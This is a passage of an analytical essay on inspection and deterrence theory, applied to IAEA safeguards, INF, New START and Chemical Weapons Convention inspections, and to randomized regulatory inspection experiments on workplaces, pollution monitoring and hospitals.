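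Each additional state under integrated safeguards is associated with about 176 fewer person-days of inspection a year. Each Additional Protocol is associated with a similar increase, presumably because the IAEA has to examine a state more closely before it can draw the broader conclusion. A state that passes through both stages would then have about as many inspection days as before. Because 138 states have a protocol but only 75 have the broader conclusion, the total effect so far would be an increase in inspection days.

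The figure of 176 is hard to believe as a saving per state. With 69 states under integrated safeguards in 2022, it would mean a total saving of about 12,000 person-days a year. Inspectors spent only slightly more, 14,000 calendar days, in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The first 53 states under integrated safeguards included the Holy See, Monaco and Palau, where inspectors can't have spent 176 days a year even before the change.

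The regression's limits explain some of this. It has 43 yearly observations and eight explanatory variables, several of which rose together over the period, so it cannot separate their effects reliably. It also has no data on individual states, so a state with dozens of reactors counts the same as one with none.

Repeating the analysis with the number of inspections instead of person-days gives the result little support. With all the variables in the model, integrated safeguards have no statistically significant effect, and the Additional Protocol is now associated with *fewer* inspections. Integrated safeguards show an effect of about ten fewer inspections per state only when the model leaves out the variables for material, facilities and protocols, and it then explains little of the variation between years.

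Another reason for caution is that each remote data stream is associated with about two and a half more person-days a year, although the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring had saved 277 person-days in 2010. Inspectors may have used the time they saved for other work. The agency may also have installed more equipment in the years when it had more to inspect.

The 2004 estimate is more plausible. Five percent of 14,000 days is 700 days, which is consistent with the several hundred that Cooley and colleagues report for reactors. But the estimate was an early one by people involved in safeguards, and the savings may have grown since. The regression supports the view that integrated safeguards reduce inspection days, but it does not reliably show by how much.

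A saving of 5 percent is small compared with the growth in the IAEA's workload. Goldschmidt expected the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan alone to increase the inspection workload by 10 percent. Between 2009 and 2014, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14 percent, and the IAEA took on 136 more facilities and other locations.

Counts of inspection person-days also leave out work at headquarters. The agency completed 5 state evaluations in 1997 and expected to complete 40 in 2001. Each took weeks or months, and Goldschmidt pointed out that writing them took inspectors away from inspections. Complementary access visits also took time. There were none before 1998, 20 in 2000 and about 95 planned for 2001. Goldschmidt expected the savings at declared facilities to offset only part of this added work.

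In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, or about two per site. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), it also bought more than 2,800 satellite images (about one per verification), maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

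### When information can replace a visit

Let *v* be the probability that visits detect a violation and *h* the probability that other information does, for example a satellite image or an export record. If the two are independent, the total detection probability is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − *h*).

Deterrence requires *P* to be at least *d*/(*b* + *d*), as before. Suppose other information detects a violation with probability 0.3. At a penalty ratio of 4, the threshold is 0.2, so the inspector needs no visits. At a ratio of 1, visits must detect a violation with probability 0.29, compared with 0.50 without this information. At a ratio of 1/9, the required probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.86.

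Information therefore saves the most visits when the penalty for a violation is heavy. If a state expects little punishment, the agency still has to visit almost as often, no matter how many satellite images it buys.

The information also has to concern the violation in question. The IAEA now starts from an acquisition path analysis, which lists the steps by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. In one of its examples, a state takes uranium from a declared conversion plant, makes it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiates them in a declared research reactor and separates the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant. The agency then aims to detect each step.

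A long path gives the IAEA several chances to detect a violation. If each of four steps independently has a 0.2 probability of detection, the probability of detection somewhere along the path is 0.59. The IAEA can reduce visits to the conversion plant and compensate by looking harder for the reprocessing plant. If it stopped visiting the conversion plant without compensating elsewhere, the probability would fall to 0.49, which is still enough to deter a violation at a penalty ratio of 4 but just short at a ratio of 1.

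Substituting information for visits works much less well when a state already has separated plutonium. The state needs no reactor or reprocessing plant, so there are fewer steps to detect, and it could turn the plutonium into bomb parts within days. Satellite images are little help in detecting someone removing the material from storage by truck. Cameras and seals at the storage site can still replace some visits because they monitor the material directly. The IAEA says that it will continue to concentrate on such material and that verifying nuclear material accounts in the field remains central to its work.

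The assumption of independence can also fail, because the state supplies much of the information itself. A government that is good at hiding a workshop is probably also good at making its declarations consistent. If the agency finds nothing wrong in ten documents that all rely on the same false declaration, it learns little more than it would from one.

A state could also comply fully while the IAEA evaluates it, obtain the broader conclusion, and start a violation afterwards, when visits are less frequent. Suppose the detection probability is 0.5 during the evaluation and 0.1 under integrated safeguards. With a penalty ratio of 4, violating during the evaluation is worth −1.5*d* to the state and violating afterwards is worth 0.5*d*, so a state that plans to violate does better by waiting. Past compliance does not make up for a low detection probability later, just as visits in March do not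 protect the inspector in Dresher's game against a violation in December. The IAEA can safely reduce visits only as far as the additional information continues to offset the lost chance of detection.

For this reason, the IAEA reviews the broader conclusion every year. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, received it for the fourth year (Rasheed, 2026, *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*). An annual review limits how long a state can benefit from an outdated conclusion, if the agency is willing to withdraw it.

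### The dispute over the State-level approach

Integrated safeguards led to a more general policy, the State-level concept, under which the IAEA writes a separate inspection plan for each state. By 2014, it had done so only for the 53 states under integrated safeguards, but it planned to do the same for all others. At a meeting of the agency's board in September 2013, a number of governments asked what this would mean for them. The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states in the first seven months of 2014 and published its replies that August.

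One concern was that the agency would use its discretion to favor some states over others. The IAEA replied that its inspectors would gain no new rights and that it did not intend to shift inspections from one group of states to another. It limited itself to six factors when adapting a plan to a state:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the latest conclusion about the state
- its nuclear facilities and technical capabilities
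- the quality of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
- whether particular measures, such as remote monitoring, are practicable there
- how it cooperates with the agency
- the agency's past experience in the state.

The IAEA described these factors as objective and ruled out political considerations. Most are fairly easy to check, but two officials could reasonably disagree about how well a state cooperates. The agency relies on standard procedures and review committees to keep such judgments consistent.

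The use of outside information was also sensitive, since it can come from third parties with their own interests. The agency answered that the overwhelming majority of its information would still come from the states themselves and from its own work, and that it would check the rest and ask the state concerned about it where appropriate.

Inspection theory suggests almost the opposite objection, that the IAEA does not distinguish between states enough. The agency's path analysis covers what a state could do and deliberately does not judge what it intends. It therefore treats two states with identical reactors as the same technical problem, even if one would lose far more than the other from being caught. If their penalty ratios are 9 and 1, deterring them requires detection probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. Using 0.5 for both is five times what the first state requires, while using 0.1 for both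 leaves the second with an expected gain of 0.8*d* from violating.

The IAEA answers that it is legally required to treat states with the same type of agreement without discrimination. There is also a practical argument for equal treatment, since an inspectorate that published its estimates of how tempted each government was to build a bomb would probably soon lose the cooperation its visits depend on. The first 53 states under integrated safeguards included Libya, which had given up a secret weapons program only in 2003.

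A state's choice to accept an Additional Protocol gives the agency some evidence about the state's incentives. The wider declarations and access are a nuisance for an honest government but a serious risk for one with a secret program, so a state that accepts them is less likely to have such a program. The agency can then visit these states less often while applying the same rule to every state. But governments also refuse the protocol for other reasons, and one that accepts it may change its plans later.

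Separate plans for each state also make the IAEA's own performance harder to judge from outside. Under the Safeguards Criteria, the agency could publish the share of facilities where it met its goals. Goldschmidt reports that in 2000 it fully met its goals for detecting the loss of a bomb's worth of material at 88 percent of the 352 facilities that held at least that much, up from 73 percent five years earlier. The figure for timeliness rose from 69 percent in 1996 to 88 percent in 2000. Once each state has its own objectives, set out in an internal document, these percentages no longer measure the same thing in every state. A government that sees fewer inspections in a neighboring state cannot easily tell whether the agency reduced them because it has better information or because it has less money.

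The IAEA argued that the old system rewarded inspectors for completing activities, whether or not these achieved their purpose. It promised to measure whether it had carried out its plans and met their objectives, and to keep reporting its performance to member states. This is a better measure in principle, but deterrence also requires the inspected party to believe the detection probability. A published score that anyone can compare from year to year probably strengthens that belief more than an internal assessment does.

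The dispute has since quieted. The IAEA's General Conference, which includes all member states, welcomed the 2014 clarifications in a resolution that the IAEA cited in its report to the 2025 conference.

In 2001, Goldschmidt raised the harder question of what to do if the agency can no longer confirm the broader conclusion. With clear evidence of a serious violation, it would take the case to its board. But it might have only unanswered questions that undermine its confidence, and he asked whether member states would then accept a return to the traditional number of inspections until the state had answered them. Like the second check after an alarm, the extra visits would let the agency raise the detection probability without accusing anyone. The state would probably still see them as an accusation, and an agency that fears this reaction may wait too long to order them.

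## Visit quotas and notice periods in arms control treaties

The IAEA has some freedom to decide how often it visits a facility, but rival states that have agreed to disarm rarely give each other that freedom. Their treaties fix how many visits each side can make, how much warning it has to give and what its inspectors can see. These rules limit the visit probability and largely determine *β* before inspectors choose a date.

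### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km within three years, and allowed them to inspect each other for thirteen years. Each side had a quota of 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces the text.

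The inspecting side had to announce a visit at least 16 hours before its team landed, but it named only the airport. Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named the site. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving that site, and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors could search for 24 hours, or 32 if the host agreed.

Inspectors could enter any space and open most containers large enough to hold a treaty missile, one of its stages or its launcher. They could look at smaller rooms and boxes only from outside. They could measure a treaty missile but not open it, and only the host could take photographs, at the inspectors' request. The size rule protects many secrets without raising *β* much, because nobody can hide a missile in a room too small for it.

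A more serious limit was that quota visits covered only declared sites, including those since closed, so inspectors could not visit an undeclared warehouse that held a missile. In December 1987, the two governments agreed in principle to allow short-notice inspections of suspected secret sites under a later treaty on long-range missiles.

Missile factories could instead be monitored permanently. Up to 30 American inspectors could stay outside the gate of the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors outside a plant at Magna, Utah. They could weigh and measure any vehicle that might hold a banned missile. They could look inside the canisters of permitted missiles only eight times a year, but the factory got no advance notice. If a plant shipped 80 missiles a year and the inspectors chose at random, each canister had a one-in-ten chance of being inspected.

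The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty's missile ban had no end date, but its inspections ended on May 31, 2001, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on February 2, 2019, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Extending the inspection rights might not have settled the dispute, because they would still have applied only to declared sites.

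### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could make 18 visits a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were "Type Two" visits to sites with only non-deployed systems. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice and named the site after landing. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* imposes restrictions at the site before the inspectors arrive.

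At a missile base, the inspectors chose a single missile and counted its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design. The chance of catching a violation this way depends on how widely the other side cheats. If 2 percent of all missiles carry too many warheads, ten visits that each check one missile at random have an 18 percent chance of finding at least one. If 7 percent do, the chance is 52 percent, and if 20 percent do, it is 89 percent. The real figures were somewhat lower because some Type One visits went to bomber bases. The visits were therefore much more likely to detect cheating on a scale that could alter the military balance than to find a single overloaded missile.

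New START's predecessor, START I, had allowed 28 visits a year. Supporters of the new treaty nevertheless claimed that inspections had become more frequent, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mullen, then the highest-ranking US officer, as expecting "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year". START I's visits had to cover 70 sites and New START's only 35, so annual visits per site rose from 0.40 to 0.51, or by 29 percent. The claimed doubling comes from counting each Type One visit as two. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, such a visit combined a check of the declared data with a warhead count, which had required separate inspections under START I. This makes a visit more thorough, which lowers *β*, but no more likely. Critics in the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) judged verification under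 the new treaty less rigorous than under the old one.

Both sides used almost all of their visit quotas. They made 328 visits in total, and the quotas for nine full years allowed 324. By October of a treaty year that began in February, the United States had made 14 of its 18 visits and Russia 12, according to the running tally *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The United States had only one Type One visit left for the remaining months. An inspector following Dresher's solution with a heavy penalty would have held more in reserve. American planners may have cared more about covering many bases than about keeping Russia uncertain in January.

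Visits under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia blocked them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, after the one extension its terms permitted. For almost six years, the probability of a visit was zero, although the quota was 18 visits a year for each side.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

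Nearly every country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The treaty has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and provides for two very different kinds of inspection.

Declared chemical plants receive routine inspections. The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, with the greatest threats in Schedule 1. Plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, which include important ingredients of chemical weapons, get at least 48 hours' notice. Plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, get at least 120 hours, as do other plants that make organic chemicals. Each of these plants can receive at most two routine visits a year. The OPCW selects the Schedule 3 and other plants partly at random but must also spread its visits fairly around the world.

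These last two groups also have a national limit. Each year, a country can receive no more than three visits plus 5 percent of its number of declared sites, and never more than 20. The next table shows what this means for a violation that stays visible all year, if inspectors never miss it and each visit goes to a different site.

| Declared sites in the country | Most visits a year | Chance that a given site gets one | Penalty ratio needed |
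|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 11.5 |
| 340 | 20 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 49 |

The limit favors countries with large chemical industries, where any given plant is least likely to be visited. The OPCW has aimed for only about 240 industry inspections a year worldwide, so actual visit rates are often lower than the limit allows.

A challenge inspection, by contrast, can take place at any location in a member state, declared or not. Any other member can request one, and there is no quota. The inspected state cannot refuse, although the OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.

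The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It can then negotiate the site's perimeter, and it has up to 108 hours after the landing to let the team inside. Under the convention's "managed access" rules, it can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to extend it.

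| | INF quota visit | New START | Chemical plants, Schedule 3 and other | Chemical challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 20, later 15, then 10 a year | 18 a year | 2 a year per plant, plus national limit | None |
| Minimum notice | 16 h before landing | 32 h before landing | 120 h before reaching the plant | 12 h before landing |
| When the host learns the site | 4 to 24 h after landing | After landing | With the notice | With the notice |
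| Who chooses the site | Inspecting side | Inspecting side | OPCW, partly at random | State making the request |
| Main limit on access | Nothing too small for a treaty item | One missile's warheads, under covers | Declared plant and its records | Managed access |

### Dividing visits among sites

Game theorists took up these treaties quickly. Brams, Davis and Kilgour (1988), in *Optimal Cheating and Inspection Strategies Under INF*, treated the INF inspections as a game between a cheater and an inspector. Kilgour's *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* (1990) was written before there was a chemical weapons convention. In its model, which is close to Dresher's problem, an inspector has a limited number of short-notice visits to one chemical plant and must decide when to use them, given how much of the treaty period remains.

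Under a quota for a whole country, the inspector must also choose which sites to visit. Kilgour addressed this choice in his 1992 paper on the cone of deterrence. The cone is even simpler for sites than for dates.

Take two sites. An undetected violation is worth 6 to the inspected party at site A, a missile plant, and 1 at site B, a depot. Detection costs it 4 at either site. In each period, the inspector makes one visit, to A with probability *p* and otherwise to B. Visits never miss, and the inspected party can violate at only one site. A violation is then worth

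6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p* at site A

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4 at site B.

| Share of visits to A | Share of visits to B | Value of violating at A | Value of violating at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 9/10 | 1/10 | −3 | 0.5 |

The inspected party violates at A if the inspector divides its visits equally, and at B if the inspector concentrates too heavily on A. The best plan makes a violation equally unattractive at both sites, in this case by sending two-thirds of visits to A. Any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 deters violations at both sites, and this range is called the cone of deterrence.

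The right split also depends on how thorough the visits are, since a site needs more frequent visits when each one is more likely to miss a violation. If visits to B miss half of all violations, B needs a visit probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2. A still needs 0.6, so the range shrinks to a single plan.

With fewer visits, the inspector may have to leave B uninspected. If it can visit in only half of all periods, it should make every visit to A. A violation is then worth 1 to the inspected party at either site, so it violates at one of them, but moving any visit from A to B would make violating at A more profitable. The INF quota also fell by half between the first three years and the last five, but by then both sides had destroyed their missiles and closed many bases, so there was less to inspect.

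Treaty rules can prevent an inspector from using the best split of visits between sites. Under the INF Treaty, neither side could make more than half of its yearly quota visits in any one "basing country", an ally such as West Germany that hosted the inspected side's missiles. If site A is in such a country and site B is elsewhere, the inspector can give A at most half the visits, and the inspected party violates at A. The OPCW's duty to spread its visits geographically has a similar effect.

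*Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) extends the problem to an inspectorate that must divide its resources among many states, each a separate player, and aims to deter all of them. But treaty negotiators may find it easier to agree on equal shares than on which country has the most to gain from cheating.

### Clearing a site before the inspectors arrive

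Giving notice of an inspection policy can help deterrence. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, find that both sides gain if the observer moves first, as long as its detection probability is above a certain threshold. But notice of a particular visit can undermine deterrence if it gives the inspected party enough time to remove all traces of a violation. The probability that the visit misses the violation, *β*, is then 1, and neither more visits nor a heavier penalty will help.

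Under the INF rules, at least 20 hours passed between the announcement of a visit and the naming of the site, and the host had another hour before removals had to stop. Under a chemical challenge inspection, the host may have 120 hours in total. But within 12 hours of the team's landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave, so a truck can leave unrecorded only during roughly the first 24 hours. The next table gives a rough judgment of what a host could remove.

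| Evidence of a violation | Removable in time? |
|---|---|
| Banned missile on a mobile launcher | Yes, it can drive away |
| Missile stage in storage | Probably, with a suitable truck |
| Launcher shelter or missile assembly line | No |
| Extra warheads on missiles in silos | On a few missiles, but not on dozens |
| Stock of a banned chemical | Yes, if it is small |
| Chemical reactors and piping | No, but they may have a legal use |
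| Chemical residue in pipes, filters and waste | Partly, since cleaning may leave traces |

The Soviet SS-20, which had prompted the INF negotiations, was the hardest case. The State Department describes it as mobile, easy to conceal and quick to redeploy. The treaty therefore supplemented surprise visits with other rules. During the elimination period, missiles had to stay in declared areas except during transits, which the owner had to report. For some bases with longer-range mobile missiles, either side could also ask the other to open the shelter roofs within six hours and display the missiles to satellites. Each side could make six such requests a year.

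Naming the site late makes cheating harder even if the cheater can clear its illegal site after every announcement. Suppose a country has 100 sites and receives 20 visits a year. If the inspector names the site in its first message, a cheater with one illegal site must clear it once every five years on average. If the inspector names the site only after landing, the cheater must clear it 20 times a year, because any visit could be to that site. If each clearing stops illegal work for four days, the cheater loses 80 days of work a year instead of less than one.

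Satellites may also detect the missiles each time the cheater removes them. If satellites have a 5 percent chance of noticing a convoy that leaves the illegal site, they have a 64 percent chance of noticing at least one of 20 convoys. When inspectors name the site in advance, that chance is about 1 percent a year. At a penalty ratio of 1, where the threshold is 0.5, late naming deters the cheater even if the inspectors themselves never find anything. This assumes that the cheater returns the missiles to the site after each visit, but a cheater with a good undeclared hiding place would leave them there.

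### Why governments accept quotas

Governments accept quotas despite their weakness in Dresher's model, largely because they will have to host inspections as well as conduct them. *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF*, an American study written before the treaty, observes that most postwar US disarmament proposals had included some form of inspection, but few of the final treaties did, because inspections were so intrusive. It also examines what reciprocal inspections would mean for the American Pershing missiles. The Soviet Union would probably demand at American bases any right that the United States obtained at Soviet ones.

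A quota limits how often foreign officers can look around a military base and interrupt its work. It also limits the host's costs. Under the INF Treaty, the host had to provide transport, meals, lodging and escorts without knowing which base would need them next. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives noted that nobody could estimate how many Soviet visits Belgium, which hosted American missiles, would get, because the quota covered all countries together. Belgium knew only that it would get at most half the total. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that inspections in countries hosting missiles required their consent, which was probably easier to obtain with a limit in place.

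Equal quotas are also easy to defend at home, even if they give unequal results. When the two sides exchanged data in 1987, the Soviet Union listed 1,752 missiles covered by the treaty and the United States listed 859. With equal quotas, the United States could make only about half as many visits per missile as the Soviet Union. Quotas proportional to the number of missiles would have given the United States about twice as many visits as the Soviet Union, which Soviet negotiators would have found hard to accept.

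Quota visits also had purposes other than catching cheaters. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes inspections as a way to confirm the data the two sides exchange, and adds that after the Cold War, monitoring could also foster cooperation and transparency. The other side's ability to count the visits matters little for these purposes. The United States and Russia also watched the same bases by satellite all year, including after the last visit. Dresher's model gives the inspector only visits, so it overstates how safe the other side would feel once the quota was used up.

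### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no quota on challenge inspections, but by the end of 2024, more than 27 years after it took effect, no member state had requested one.

The United States has publicly accused several members of the convention, including Russia, Iran and Syria, of violating it, but did not request a challenge inspection of any of them. The inspected party therefore has reason to think that the chance of one is low even after others suspect it. Without these accusations, the lack of requests could have meant that the threat was working, because states request a challenge inspection when they suspect a violation.

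A state that requests an inspection takes a considerable risk, because the request is a public accusation and the accused has up to five days to remove evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accuser looks reckless, and the accused looks innocent even if it broke the treaty. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and can expect a request against one of its own laboratories in return. In the false-alarm model, these risks raise *g*, the inspector's loss from a false alarm, and the loss falls on a single government instead of an agency.

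Suppose a violation is under way and other members have a 50 percent chance of suspecting it. If one of them then requests an inspection with probability 0.02, and *β* is 0.5 because of the delay, the detection probability is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.005. Deterrence would require a penalty ratio of 199. If members who suspected a violation requested an inspection half the time, a ratio of 7 would be enough. An INF team could visit a base without accusing anyone, because both sides expected it to use its quota.

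## Experiments with random and predictable inspections

Treaty inspections have produced few confirmed violations to learn from. Domestic regulators inspect thousands of companies, and some choose them at random, as in a medical trial. These inspections and laboratory games allow better tests of inspection theory than treaties do, although a company facing a regulator is in a different position from a state facing other states.

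### Random visits to Californian workplaces

Regulators usually send inspectors where they expect trouble, for example after an accident. Inspected workplaces are therefore more dangerous than average to begin with, so a simple comparison with other workplaces would make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit can make inspections look more effective than they are, because a more normal year often follows an unusually bad one, even without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which concerns US workplace inspections, reports that even studies that match similar workplaces or adjust for their differences can produce highly inaccurate results.

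California's workplace safety agency makes some of its inspections at random, which avoids this problem. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared changes over time at 409 randomly inspected workplaces with changes at 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

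This is good evidence that visits improve safety, but it tests inspection games only indirectly, because the study measures the effect of receiving a visit and the games are mostly about the effect of expecting one. Firms in both groups had the same chance of a visit beforehand, so the comparison leaves out any injuries that the prospect of a visit prevented. The program as a whole may therefore have reduced injuries by more than 9 percent.

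The models also don't predict the effect that the researchers did find. If an agency chooses each year's visits independently, a visit this year does not change the chance of one next year, so a fully informed employer has no reason to behave differently afterwards. Perhaps employers did not take the risk seriously until an inspector arrived, or perhaps inspectors pointed out hazards that employers had overlooked, which would improve safety without deterring anyone. The models can't account for the second explanation because they treat every violation as deliberate.

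### Twice as many visits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested whether more frequent inspections increase compliance. They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The regulator doubled its inspection rate at a treatment group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

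The researchers attribute this weak effect to poor targeting. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator assigned at its own discretion. The regulator concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half the plants received less than one. In simulations based on the experiment, discretionary inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

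A regulator can achieve this without very good information. Suppose that 10 plants out of 100 cause nearly all the excess pollution, and that only visits to those plants reduce it. If visits were random, 10 percent would go to those plants. If the regulator knows enough to send 30 percent of its visits there, the average visit achieves three times as much as a random one, even though most visits still go to the wrong plants. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, and they conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

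The deterrence threshold suggests another reason why doubling the visits might achieve little. Suppose the extra visits raise the detection probability from 0.05 to 0.10. A plant with a penalty ratio of 4 would still profit from polluting, because its threshold is 0.2. Only plants with a ratio between 9 and 19 would change their behavior, since those with lower ratios would continue to pollute and those with higher ratios were already complying.

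The result is an argument against visiting every plant equally often, but not against random dates. A regulator can use its information to decide how often to visit each plant and still draw the dates at random. Inspection theory does not recommend equally frequent visits either. In Kilgour's model of two sites, the inspector makes more visits to the site where a violation is worth more.

Targeting weakens deterrence at the plants that look clean. If a violation stays visible for one month and a plant expects one visit a year at a random date, the chance of detection is 1/12, which deters the plant only at a penalty ratio of 11 or more. A ratio of 0.2 is enough to deter a plant that expects visits in ten different months. A polluter who knew what the regulator looks for could try to seem clean and so receive fewer visits. The threefold advantage is also simulated. The experiment varied the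 number of visits, and the comparison between targeted and random visits depends on the researchers' model of how the regulator and the plants behave.

Another reform in Gujarat changed the quality of inspections instead of their number. Plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on them, so the auditors had a reason to report low pollution. According to EPIC, the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, removing this conflict of interest in a test group reduced inaccurate reports by nearly 80 percent. Pollution from the plants in that group fell by 28 percent over the following year.

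In the models' terms, the reform lowered *β*. If, for example, an auditor conceals a violation with probability 0.75, an 80 percent reduction lowers that to 0.15, and the chance that an audit reveals the violation rises from 0.25 to 0.85. This more than triples the detection probability, whereas doubling the number of audits could at most double it.

### Air pollution on days without monitoring

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) unintentionally tested predictable inspections for decades. It requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. Many monitoring stations measure these particles only every sixth day, because staff have to collect filters and send them to a laboratory. At the end of each year, the EPA publishes the next year's monitoring dates on its website. It chose a regular cycle partly because a random one would cost more to administer.

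Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite passed over each station at about 10:30 every morning and measured particles in the air over an area of 10 by 10 km. The study covers 1,193 stations in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Since nothing else is likely to follow a six-day cycle, any regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days is probably a response to the monitoring schedule.

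| Stations and period | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored every sixth day, average | 1.6% |
| The same, after a month above the limit for annual averages | More than 7% |
| The same, when pollution was far below the limit | None detected |
| Monitored every third day | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Monitored every day | None detected |
| After a station had closed | None detected |

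The last two rows are checks on the method. At stations that operated every day, pollution did not differ on the dates when other stations were monitoring. Zou also found that areas around 490 stations that later closed had 2.1 percent more pollution on unmonitored days before the closure, and that this gap disappeared afterwards. Monitors for toxic pollutants that have no legal limit showed no gap either, although most of them followed the same calendar.

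The average gap of 1.6 percent includes many counties that were in no danger of exceeding the limit and so had little reason to respond. At the stations most at risk, a gap of 7 percent could decide whether a county complies. If the gap stayed that large all year and applied equally to the air at ground level, a county with a true average of 15.8 micrograms per cubic meter would record 14.9, just below the limit of 15. But the gap was this large only after bad months, so few counties would gain that much.

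Local governments seem to have been partly responsible. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings that asked people to drive less or save energy because of bad air. Governments were about 10 percent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, so the monitoring schedule influenced roughly 100 of the warnings. A county's factories would find it hard to coordinate by themselves, and unlike local officials, they typically do not see recent air quality results. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and can presumably cut production for a day.

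Monitoring every third day instead of every sixth almost eliminated the average gap, but Zou still detected a response at stations far from any that operated daily. Daily monitoring would solve the problem, but on EPA figures from 1993 it costs about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. Another option, from inspection theory, is to keep the dates secret and choose them at random. A city that wanted to look clean on monitored days would then have to reduce pollution every day. But the staff who change the filters would have to know the dates, and many of them work for state and local governments, which are themselves subject to the penalties.

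An inspected party that operates the instruments can switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021; journal version 2026), Mu, Rubin and Zou compared the dates of monitor shutdowns with local governments' warnings of bad air. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that seemed to shut down strategically. Their results suggest that most monitors are not misused in this way, but random dates offer no protection against those that are, because *β* is 1 on any day when the monitor is off.

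Giving the monitoring job to an outside company may not be enough. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, concerns private firms that operate monitoring stations in Chinese cities. Some cities signed other contracts with the firm assigned to them, and air pollution dropped around the time they signed. A reform affected such contracts in cities whose officials were still eligible for promotion, but not where officials were 58 or older. This suggests that officials bought favorable treatment when their careers depended on the results.

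### Surprise visits to hospitals and nursing homes

Studies of health care give a different result. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. All of them received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and assumed the inspection would take place in the two days before the meeting. The inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months earlier at the other 12.

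The inspectors made about 16,200 ratings of hospital departments on 113 indicators, such as whether staff followed safety procedures. Hospitals with unannounced visits met the standard 0.6 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval was from 2.5 points less often to 1.3 points more often. The researchers had expected unannounced visits to find problems in about 10 percent of ratings and announced visits in 5 percent. The results rule out a difference that large.

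This does not show that surprise is useless, because the hospitals had little reason to prepare for either kind of visit. The researchers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect any hospital's accreditation. In the simple model, *b* is then close to zero, and a party that loses nothing when inspectors find a violation has no reason to hide it. The Danish system also normally had no formal financial penalties, though it published each hospital's status online.

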